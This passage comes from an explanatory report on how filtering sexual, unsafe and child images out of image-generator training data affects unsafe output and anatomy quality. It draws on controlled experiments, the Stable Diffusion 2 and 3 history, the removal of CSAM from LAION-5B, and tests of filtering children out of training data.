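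OpenAI's later descriptions are shorter. The *Sora System Card*, for its video generator, describes filtering as an extra layer of defence that removes the most explicit and violent material before training. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, in 2026, OpenAI mentions safety classifiers that "help prevent or reduce" harmful training content, including sexual material involving minors, but does not state how much they remove or whether they remove images of women more often than images of men.

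### A controlled test of filtering

Comparing released models can't show how much filtering achieves, because the models differ in too many other ways. Friedrich and colleagues repeatedly trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model, changing little except the number of training images and the share that were unsafe.

Two of the nine "unsafe" categories in this experiment are sexual content and nudity. The others are hate, violence, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. One of the researchers, Felix Friedrich, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models and supplied some of the computing. Two others belong to Lab1141, a collaboration with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The team released its models, pictures and labels to other researchers on request, so they can check the results.

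The collection contained 7.94 million AI-generated pictures with captions. LlavaGuard, an AI model that checks images against a safety policy, labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe. The researchers removed these images from one version of the collection and repeated them in two others until they made up 5% of one and 9.6% of the other. They also built smaller collections of one million and 100,000 images.

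Each trained model then generated 10,000 pictures. A thousand of the prompts were harmless, and the other 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to elicit something unsafe, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting repeats | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
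| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Three other classifiers gave different rates of unsafe output for the same pictures, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the cleanest model. By all three measures, though, more unsafe training images led to more unsafe output.

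The last column mostly reflects the adversarial prompts, the only ones on which filtering made a clear difference in this experiment. On harmless prompts, every model produced between 0.5% and 1.5% unsafe pictures, with no clear relation to its training data. On adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images to 29.2% for the model trained on the most.

The unsafe rate depends partly on chance. When the researchers retrained two of the models with four more random starting points each, the average unsafe rate was 17.7% for the fully filtered version and 21.8% for the one with 1.2%. The fully filtered models varied more, from about 14% to 19%, but the two averages were clearly different.

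### Why the last one per cent matters most

The unsafe rate climbs quickly at first and then levels off. Friedrich and colleagues describe this with a curve that pharmacologists use for the effect of a dose:

$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta\,\frac{p^n}{h^n + p^n}$$

- $p$ is the percentage of unsafe training images, and $q(p)$ the percentage of unsafe output.
- $q_0$ is the output rate with no unsafe training images, 16.6%.
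- $\Delta$ is the most that unsafe training images can add, 10.6 points.
- $h$ is the dose that has half of this effect, 1.2%.
- $n$ controls how steep the curve is, here 1.16.

At $p = 1.2$ the fraction is one half, so the curve gives 16.6 + 5.3 = 21.9%. At $p = 9.6$ it gives 26.3%. The curve has four adjustable numbers and is based on only seven models, so it summarises the results and shouldn't be used to predict other models. But the measurements also flatten as the unsafe share rises. Cutting that share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by about four. A filter that leaves half of the sexual images in place may therefore achieve little if there were many to start with. This supports OpenAI's decision to miss as few sexual images as possible.

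The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held eight million images and 26.2% when it held one million. When unsafe images made up 1.2% of the collection, the results were nearly the same for both sizes.

This makes sense because each model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time. It therefore processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, whatever the size of the collection, and images from a smaller collection were repeated more often. If 1.2% of the collection is unsafe, about 310,000 of the images processed are unsafe. At 9.6%, the number is about 2.5 million.

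This effect could depend on the share of unsafe images in the training data or on how many times the model trains on them. To separate the two, the researchers trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, which doubled its exposure to unsafe images. Its unsafe output hardly changed, rising from 18.4% to 18.8%. This was a single training run, so the evidence is weaker than for the main result.

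The finding seems to conflict with the toy experiments of Okawa and colleagues, in which learning depended on the number of examples of a combination in the data. But the two results may describe different stages of learning. A model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept at all, and even the smallest collection here had 1,200 unsafe images. Past that minimum, the concept's share of the data may determine how readily it appears.

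### Nudity and sexual content

The headline figures understate what filtering did for sexual pictures. Friedrich and colleagues also report the results by category. For the four large collections, with the other seven categories added together, the percentages of all generated pictures are:

| Unsafe share of training images | Nudity | Sexual content | Other seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
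| 1.2% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| 9.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 17.4% |

Removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2% of the original training data, cut nudity by 40% and sexual content by 25%, but everything else by only 11%. Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content were also the most closely correlated with the share of unsafe images in the training data.

The number of training images in each category did not explain this. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, compared with 27.9% for nudity, yet removing them had less effect. The researchers suggest that a model has to have seen a naked body to draw one, but can convey humiliation or hatred by combining things that are harmless by themselves. This fits the distinction between the skills needed for both sexual and ordinary pictures and the intimate anatomy that ordinary pictures seldom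 show.

Researchers tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the overall rate of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year, while the rate of nudity stayed flat. They take this as a sign that developers filter sexual material and pay less attention to other unsafe material, though companies rarely disclose enough about their training data to confirm it.

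Filtering still fell far short of preventing nudity. A fully filtered model produced 609 unsafe pictures from a sample of 4,000 prompts, including 154 from prompts in the nudity category. The sample should have contained about 400 nudity prompts, so nearly four in ten of them gave an unsafe result.

None of the figures measures abuse directly. The researchers did not train or test on illegal material, which would have been against the law. Filtering out sexual images also does not remove a model's ability to reproduce a real person's face. Keeping children out of the training data is a separate method, tested in separate experiments.

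### What remains after filtering

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images, which could explain the remaining 16.6% of unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection with only the images that all four classifiers had passed. This removed another 14.7% of the images, most of which only LlamaGuard-3 had flagged, and unsafe output fell only to 13.6%.

Missed images seem to explain part of the remaining unsafe output. LlavaGuard passed 80,366 pictures that at least two of the three other classifiers had flagged, almost as many as the 96,000 it had removed. Taking out those 96,000 lowered unsafe output by four points, so a further drop of three points is about what one would expect. That still leaves most of the unsafe output.

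The researchers also tested whether AI-generated training pictures were to blame. They trained another model on 1.49 million real photographs from MONET that LlavaGuard had passed, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%. The photographs had different captions and formed a smaller collection, so realism may not be the only cause. Results also varied widely between filters. MONET's own NSFW scores put none of the 1.5 million sampled photographs above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, but 6.1% were flagged by at least one of the four classifiers. Some of that difference comes from violence, weapons and other categories that an NSFW filter may ignore.

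The text encoder also accounts for some of the unsafe pictures that remain after filtering. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to drop NSFW concepts. With SafeCLIP as the text encoder, the fully filtered model produced 9.6% unsafe pictures, compared with 14.7% for ordinary CLIP and 16.6% for the default encoder. When the training data kept its original 1.2% of unsafe images, the SafeCLIP model produced 13.0%, so filtering and the safer encoder together reduced unsafe output more than either did alone.

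The researchers then looked for the cause in the default encoder. They computed the average difference between its codes for unsafe and safe prompts and subtracted it from every prompt's code, but the unsafe rate did not fall. They conclude by elimination that the denoising network probably assembles unsafe pictures from parts it learned from safe ones, as the coloured-shape experiments would suggest.

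That is plausible, particularly for violence or self-harm, but the experiment doesn't rule out every other explanation. Training also used DINOv2, an image-recognition network trained on pictures from outside the filtered collection, to help evaluate the model's outputs. The model may have gained some knowledge from DINOv2, much as CLIP could steer the GLIDE model trained without images of people toward faces.

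Whether a filtered model still produces an unsafe picture depends partly on the random noise it starts from. The team gave one fully filtered model 256 prompts and generated 16 pictures for each. For 57% of the prompts, none of the pictures was unsafe; for 2%, all of them were; and for about 40%, the result varied with the starting noise. A test that generates one picture per prompt will therefore undercount the prompts that can produce unsafe pictures.

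### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

After a model's main training, developers usually fine-tune it on a small set of attractive images before releasing it. For this step, Friedrich and colleagues used Alchemist, a public set of about 3,000 high-quality pictures. None of the four classifiers had flagged any of them.

After fine-tuning, every model produced a higher share of unsafe output. Among the models trained on the large collections, the increase was largest for the one trained on no unsafe images, which rose 8.7 points to 25.3%. That is about the same as the 25.5% produced before fine-tuning by the model whose training data contained 5% unsafe images. This filtered model was still the safest of the seven, but the gap between it and the model with 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

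The cause is uncertain. The researchers think that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, and that classifiers flag realistic pictures more readily than clumsy ones. If so, part of the increase comes from unsafe scenes that the model had been drawing all along, but too badly for the classifiers to flag. Either way, a safety test done before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the safety of the model that users will get.

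### What filtering costs in quality

Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on general quality in this experiment. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which reflects how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones; lower scores are better. The fully filtered model scored 28.1, and the model trained with the original 1.2% of unsafe images scored 27.9, a negligible difference. Two other scores, for how well images match their prompts and how much people are likely to prefer them, also hardly changed.

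Those scores come from a filter that removed about one image in eighty, and removing a much larger share can hurt performance. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) labelled some 38% of CC12M, a public collection of about 12 million captioned images, as restricted. The restricted categories covered weapons, copyrighted characters, children and five harmless subjects used as a test, but not nudity.

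Filtering a restricted subject out of the training data reduced how often a model drew it when asked, from 56.4% of prompts to 5.9%. But the model trained on the filtered data also followed unrelated prompts less well. It scored 79.3 on DPG-Bench, a test with long and detailed prompts, compared with 84.2 for the model trained on all the data. Sundara Rajan and colleagues argue that a model also learns about light, shadow and camera angles from a picture of a rifle, and that filtering out the picture removes that information too.

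One proposed method keeps the restricted pictures but separates what the model learns from them. A language model splits each caption in two, so that "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand". One part of the network learns from the first description, and a shared part learns from the second. After training, the developer removes the part that learned about rifles. On CC12M, this recovered much of the quality lost to filtering, with a DPG-Bench score of 82.3. But when prompted for the restricted subject, the model still drew it 13.3% of the time, more than twice the rate with plain filtering.

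The two experiments are compatible. How much a filter harms a model depends on how many pictures it removes and on whether the model can learn the same things from the rest. A filter for explicit images may remove only one or two per cent of a general collection and leave millions of clothed people in it, while one that flags swimwear, dance and life drawing removes pictures from which a model would learn how bodies look and move. FID is a poor measure of that kind of loss because it compares whole sets of pictures, most of which may contain no people. It can stay level while a model gets worse at something specific, such as generating human bodies, which users of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 complained about.

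## Whether filtering damages the drawing of human bodies

Many users of image generators think a model needs nudes to learn how a body fits together, much as art students learn by drawing nude models. They think filtering nudes out of the training data makes pictures of clothed people worse too. Justin Maier, the founder of Civitai, a site where people share image models, blamed filtering for badly drawn bodies in SDXL, the July 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, he argued that a model that hadn't properly learned to draw penises would also draw funny-looking fingers.

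Nude pictures may teach a model something that clothed ones can't, such as how a thigh joins the hip. In that case, a developer has to choose between good anatomy and a model without nudity. But nudes may matter little, and the problem may be that the filter removes many clothed people by mistake, leaving too few bodies of any kind in the training data. A more accurate filter could solve that.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

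Stability AI removed NSFW images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that an open model couldn't include both children and NSFW content. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users called the removal censorship. Others complained about the results. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a post on the software company's blog, attributes poorer pictures of people, whether sexual or not, to "an overly aggressive NSFW filter."

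The filter used punsafe, a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) that LAION provides for the images in its collection. A classifier computes the score from CLIP's numerical summary of each image. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) notes that LAION reported the classifier labelled 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images correctly, and that LAION recommended a limit of 0.5. Stability AI chose 0.1, which also removes many images that score closer to safe than to unsafe.

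For version 2.1, released on 7 December, the company loosened the filter by raising the limit to 0.98. A holiday photograph with a score of 0.3 would fail the old limit and pass the new one, but so would a nude with a score of 0.9.

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, adapted from the developers' own card, lists the training steps. Both versions came in two picture sizes, and each 2.1 model continued from its 2.0 counterpart:

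| Model | Steps with limit 0.1 | Steps with limit 0.98 | Share of steps with the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | none | 0% |
| 2.1, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | 220,000 | 14% |
| 2.0, 768 pixels | 1,690,000 | none | 0% |
| 2.1, 768 pixels | 1,745,000 | 155,000 | 8% |

The looser limit therefore applied only at the end of training. Even so, at the batch size of 2,048 listed in the card, the smaller model processed about 450 million images in those last 220,000 steps, counting repeats.

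In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI attributed the problem to the filter's mistakes, writing that the first filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It said the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false alarms, and that the resulting model drew better anatomy and hands.

Other evidence makes it plausible that filtering removed images of clothed people. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that LAION's first NSFW classifier, which may not be the one that produced the punsafe scores, wrongly discarded 7.96% of safe images. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, the classifier supplied with LAION-5B flagged many ordinary photographs of women.

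Version 2.1's limit of 0.98 is far looser than the 0.5 that LAION recommended for excluding the most explicit images. Some nudes probably came back along with the clothed people, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them helped. Version 2.1 also had more training. To separate the effect of the extra training from that of the filter, someone would have to train version 2.0 for another 220,000 steps with the limit still at 0.1, then compare its images of people with version 2.1's.

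The change from version 1 to version 2.0 is even harder to interpret, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that celebrities and artists' styles became harder to generate because of how the new version encoded data, not because the company had filtered out the artists, and that users had to learn new ways of writing prompts. Someone who reused an old prompt and got a worse portrait couldn't tell whether the filter or the encoder was responsible.

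Version 2.1 still produced nudity on the I2P prompts, probably because the looser limit let some nude pictures into its final training steps. So its output is also weaker evidence that filtered models can assemble naked bodies from harmless pictures.

### The woman on the grass

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew much harsher complaints than version 2.0. Stability AI released the open-weight model, which has two billion parameters, on 12 June 2024. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company promised realistic hands and faces. Within days, users were posting images of people with three legs and with arms that merged into legs, according to Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans*.

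PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* shows Stable Diffusion 3 failing on ordinary prompts, including a person napping in a living room and a woman lying on a beach. One user reported getting about one decent image in 20. The model's images of women lying on grass became a running joke. However, the model was good at lettering, a long-standing weakness of image generators.

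Many users blamed the removal of adult images. 404 Media could not confirm this, and Stability AI did not respond to its questions. The company did filter the data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper for the series, describes using NSFW-detection models to remove explicit images before large-scale training. The same step removed near-duplicates and images with low aesthetic ratings. The paper gives no threshold for the NSFW filter, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was as strict as the one for version 2.0.

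Stability AI came closest to naming a cause in July, when its *License Update* attributed the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". This explanation doesn't mention nudity, and it leaves open why the poses were rare. An NSFW filter could easily remove too many pictures of people lying down, since many such pictures show beds and beaches. But most photographs of people show them standing or sitting anyway, and the aesthetic filter may have removed some of the rest.

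Safety training may also cause badly drawn bodies. Stability AI's launch Q&A, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, mentions "embedded safeguards" and training to resist requests for unsafe content. Changing a model to suppress nudity can also make it worse at drawing ordinary bodies, even if its training data was adequate.

This explanation fits some users' experience better than missing data does. They reported getting better bodies when they put NSFW terms in the negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. In classifier-free guidance, the negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so each step pushes the picture away from those terms. If the model had learned nothing about them, this should have done little for anatomy. But 404 Media reports the improvement only as users' experience, without counts, and negative prompts can improve pictures for other reasons.

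Model size may also have mattered. Hanno Basse, Stability AI's chief technology officer, said in VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models* that several model and dataset choices for the eight-billion-parameter version had not suited the smaller Medium. By his account, the data may have been part of the problem but not all of it.

In October 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5, acknowledging that its predecessor "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". The announcement included a picture of a woman lying on grass, which PetaPixel noted with some amusement in *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass*. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* mentions changes to the new Medium model's architecture and training procedure.

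The new models also learned from filtered data, according to the catalogue page for Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024). Stability AI therefore got them to draw a presentable woman on grass while still filtering, although it may have loosened the filter. Maier said that the company had filtered SDXL's data too, yet Techzine reports that SDXL Turbo, a faster relative, had none of Medium's problems. Contrary to the users' theory, filtering alone doesn't seem to be enough to deform bodies that badly.

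### Why quality scores can miss a bad body

In the controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, removing the unsafe images left general quality scores unchanged. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between released models, because only the data differed. How much it counts against the claim that filtering damages the drawing of bodies depends on whether badly drawn bodies would lower those scores.

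To compute FID, a program passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the program compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

- $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and the generated pictures.
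- $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary within each set.
- $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix, which turns the difference in variation into a single number.

The experiment used captions from COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. Suppose 1% of the captions call for someone lying down, and a model ruins all of those pictures but otherwise matches the real photographs perfectly. Suppose also that ruining a picture shifts its features by a squared distance of 100, which is large compared with the experiment's FID scores of about 28.

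The average across all the pictures then moves by only a hundredth of that shift, so the first part of the formula grows by $0.01^2 \times 100 = 0.01$. The second part can add at most 0.99, so a model that fails completely at one kind of pose would lose at most one point. The seven models in the experiment ranged from 26.3 to 28.1, so a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed. The effect is harder to predict for a real model, because it never matches the photographs perfectly. The damage could even improve its score.

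FID missed a defect in this experiment. The model trained on only 100,000 images scored 26.5, slightly better than the 28.1 of the fully filtered model trained on eight million. But when the comparison used features from a different network, DINO, the distance from the reference pictures roughly doubled with the small collection. Friedrich and colleagues took this as a sign of less varied output.

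Their other two scores have a similar weakness. One measures how well a picture matches its caption, and a picture of a three-legged woman lying on a lawn still matches "a woman lying on grass" quite well. The other predicts which pictures people would prefer. It might penalize the extra leg, but averaging over everyday captions would dilute the penalty.

The filter in this experiment also removed only 1.2% of the images. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found that over 90% of LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B, scores below 0.2 on LAION's scale. A limit of 0.2 would therefore remove up to a tenth of that selection, and Stable Diffusion 2.0's limit of 0.1 would remove at least as many images. The proportion in the full collection may differ, but a filter that strict probably removes several times as many pictures as the experiment's did. The experiment's training pictures also all came from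 other image generators, which had already learned from their own data how to draw people.

Stability AI's tests could also miss problems with drawing human bodies. Esser and colleagues asked raters which of two pictures followed the prompt better, looked better, or had more accurate spelling. They also used GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model draws the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Their two-billion-parameter model, the size of Medium, scored 0.62, against 0.55 for SDXL. Stability AI later wrote that its pre-release testing had shown Medium to be much better than SDXL in most cases. A model could achieve both results and still be unable to draw someone taking a nap.

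### Counting bodily errors

Newer benchmarks look for mistakes in the body itself. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) introduced Distortion-5K, a set of about 5,000 generated pictures of people, some normal and some distorted, with the faulty regions marked. The researchers found that nearly half of the generated pictures of people had distortions such as extra hands, missing fingers or fused body parts. Less than a year earlier, 404 Media had called such errors largely solved, especially for models that users had fine-tuned. Both descriptions may be reasonable, since a picture with a missing finger counts as distorted even though many people would not notice it.

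A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) uses a checklist that includes joints bent in impossible directions, extra or missing limbs, and limbs that blend into clothes or furniture. A judge then marks each picture as either distorted or not. This test would catch most of the pictures of women on the grass, but a slightly odd elbow either counts the same as a missing leg or doesn't count at all.

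Other benchmarks use different categories. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares several and notes that AIGC Human-Aware 1K has labels for extra and missing parts but none for deformed ones. That benchmark's annotators sometimes marked a hand as missing when it would be labeled deformed in another benchmark. MagicBench, which has pictures from more recent generators, groups such faults under "abnormal human anatomy". Comparing error rates from different benchmarks therefore doesn't by itself show that models have improved.

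An error rate also doesn't show what caused the errors. Maier's argument was about fingers, but *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) attributes badly drawn hands to the way they hold objects and overlap with other parts of the body, which makes them hard to learn and draw. Training on nudes would do little to fix that. Most photographs of clothed people show bare hands, so a filter that removes only nudity leaves a model plenty of hands to learn from. Filtering is a more plausible cause of errors in hips, shoulders and torsos, which clothes usually hide.

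Linking a model's errors to filtering also requires knowing how its developer filtered the data. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers usually don't disclose their training data in detail. The Stable Diffusion 2 card is more informative than the later descriptions of "filtered" data for versions 3 and 3.5 because it gives exact filtering limits.

Aubin and colleagues were more open about MONET, their public collection. They show how the images scored on each of their NSFW classifiers, where they set the limits, and examples from either side. Many of the rejected pictures were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. In one band of scores, the nudity was mostly in sculptures and paintings. If training on nudes does help a model learn anatomy, excluding pictures like these would make it worse at drawing bodies, and few developers would have a strong reason to exclude them.

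### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would train four models that differ only in which pictures of people they see:

| | Keep clothed people whom a strict filter would wrongly remove | Remove them |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep nudes** | Model A | Model B |
| **Remove nudes** | Model C | Model D |

Model D corresponds to a strict filter like the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and model C to a filter that makes no mistakes. The researchers would replace each nude with a picture of a clothed person in a similar pose, so that removing nudity doesn't also reduce the number of bodies. They would replace each wrongly removed picture of a person with a picture without people. If nudes show anatomy that models can't learn from pictures of clothed people, C should draw clothed people worse than A. If the filter's mistakes cause the damage, B should draw them worse than A, and C should be about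 as good as A.

The test prompts should ask for clothed people in many positions, including lying down, climbing, bending over and embracing. Raters who don't know which model made a picture would mark the bodily errors. A common rule of thumb gives the number of pictures they need from each model:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the expected error rate and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With an error rate of 50% and a difference of five percentage points, $n$ is $16 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2 = 1{,}600$. The researchers should also train each model several times from different random starting points, since a single run may be unusually good or bad. They should apply safety training only after that, to copies of the models, to measure how much damage it does by itself.

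Researchers could run half of this experiment without any explicit pictures. They could train models C and D on a collection like MONET. Aubin and colleagues publish an NSFW score for every image in it, so the filter for D would be easy to tighten. Training models A and B requires lawful pictures of nude adults, and the original LAION-5B would be a bad source. 404 Media reported in December 2023 that the dataset contained more than a thousand verified instances of CSAM.

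## Keeping children and sexual content apart in the training data

LAION-5B consists of links to pictures on the open web, including child sexual abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources of these images. The underlying report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), documents many hundreds of known instances.

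The researchers found the abuse images without viewing any of them. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. A program can compute the hash of a new picture and look it up in the list without anyone opening the file.

LAION withdrew the collection on the day the report came out and released a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its index with about 16 million hashes, mostly from British and Canadian child-protection groups, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. The new edition has 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. One version also leaves out most NSFW images, about 3% of the original. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. But hash lists contain only images that somebody has already reported, so the bound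 doesn't cover unreported abuse images.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned version but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" as well. That same week, the company Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion.

### Why removing known abuse images is not enough

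Developers have to remove CSAM from training data whatever the effect on the model. The pictures record real abuse, and possessing them is a crime. A model can also reproduce the kinds of picture it trained on. But LAION's 2,236 links to suspected CSAM were only about one in 2.6 million of its links, and a model trained without them could still learn nearly as much about children and about sex.

Creţu and colleagues argue that a model trained on separate pictures of children and of sexual conduct may combine the two through compositional generalization. To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of these categories from the training data, which would also remove any CSAM because it falls into both.

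*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, applies this reasoning. Among other measures, it recommends keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content. It came out of a working group that Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, set up with AI companies in July 2023, according to their *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. Contributors included Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai.

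Thorn (2024) announced the first company pledges in April 2024. Its later list names Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

The companies committed to broad principles, and the wording varies. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes an explicit promise to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content "in our training datasets", while Meta (2024) adopted the principles "to be applied as appropriate". A company can keep the explicit promise by removing either the depictions of children or the sexual content. Read literally, the promise would also allow a company to keep the two in separate datasets and train one model on both, which would defeat the purpose. Few developers disclose their training data, so outsiders can't easily check what any of them does.

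### Finding the pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues were the first to measure whether removing images of children from training data works, in a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They began with the filter, testing more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. Some looked for words in the caption, some estimated ages from faces, and some put a question about the picture to an AI model that can read images.

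They used two public collections. CC3M has captioned pictures of all kinds, of which they could still download 2.3 million. LAION-Face has only pictures with a human face, and they obtained 34.3 million. People labelled a sample from each: 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M and 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face. The table gives the method that found the most children in each group:

| Collection | What the method examined | Children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
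|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions help because they sometimes mention a child the image detector misses, but they also cause false alarms. The method that reached 93.9% searches each caption for any of 556 terms, even inside longer words, so it flags "celebration" for containing "brat".

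The best method for LAION-Face would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400, so the researchers used the method that worked best on CC3M for both collections. This method detected 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face. It removed more than a quarter of all pictures in each collection, although only about 7% of CC3M and 12% of LAION-Face show children. For every picture of a child it removed from CC3M, it also removed about three pictures without children.

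At least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. By the same calculation, a filter that misses 6% of the children would leave millions of them in a collection of two billion pictures.

### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and the unfiltered collections. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the pictures and the random starting point. The models used the design of the first Stable Diffusion, with a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder.

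Testing whether these models could produce CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers tested a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. "Child" was the concept they had filtered out, and "wearing glasses" stood in for sexual conduct. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognizable a person is and whether viewers take the person for a child.

Human raters, most of them recruited online, recorded on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. Raters also estimated the person's age and noted whether the picture looked like a photograph or a work of art.

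### How many attempts a user needs

A filter that makes success less likely may only force people to try more often. Creţu and colleagues therefore measured protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability $r$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. The number they report is the smallest $n$ that makes this at least $\alpha$:

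$$Q_\alpha = \min\{\,n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha\,\}$$

They set $\alpha$, the required probability of at least one success, to 0.95. If half of all attempts give a child wearing glasses, then $r = 0.5$ and the user needs five attempts, because four succeed at least once with a probability of 93.75% and five with a probability of 96.9%. If a filter reduced $r$ to 0.2, the user would need 14 attempts, which give 95.6%, while 13 give 94.5%. When $r$ is small, the number of attempts needed is close to $3/r$, or about 3,000 for a success rate of one in a thousand.

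The filtered CC3M model required 12 attempts and the filtered LAION-Face model required 9. With more effort, the researchers reduced these to 9 and 7. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24%, even though the model's developers had removed nearly 94% of the children from its training data.

For comparison, the researchers suggest what adequate protection might look like. A developer could choose a period that an abuser should have to spend, such as 20 years, and require that

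$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

- $t_1$ is the time it takes to modify the model, which is zero for someone who uses it as it is.
- $t_2$ is the time it takes to make and check one picture.
- $t_{\max}$ is the chosen period.

At five seconds per picture, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts. The success rate would have to fall to roughly one in 42 million. After filtering, these models' success rate was still about ten million times higher than that.

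The formula treats attempts as independent, although a real user learns from failures. It also uses an average over many prompts, some of which work better than others. Even allowing for both simplifications, a filter that fails within a dozen attempts is inadequate.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower figures for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering will protect even less in the far larger collections that companies use. They may be right, but the filter also worked less well on LAION-Face, where it cut the share of pictures showing children from about 12% to 2%, compared with about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M. Friedrich and colleagues found in experiments that unsafe output depended much more on the share of unsafe training images than on their number. Filtering might therefore protect more than Creţu and colleagues expect if a company has billions of pictures and an excellent filter.

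### Older children, and no protection for open weights

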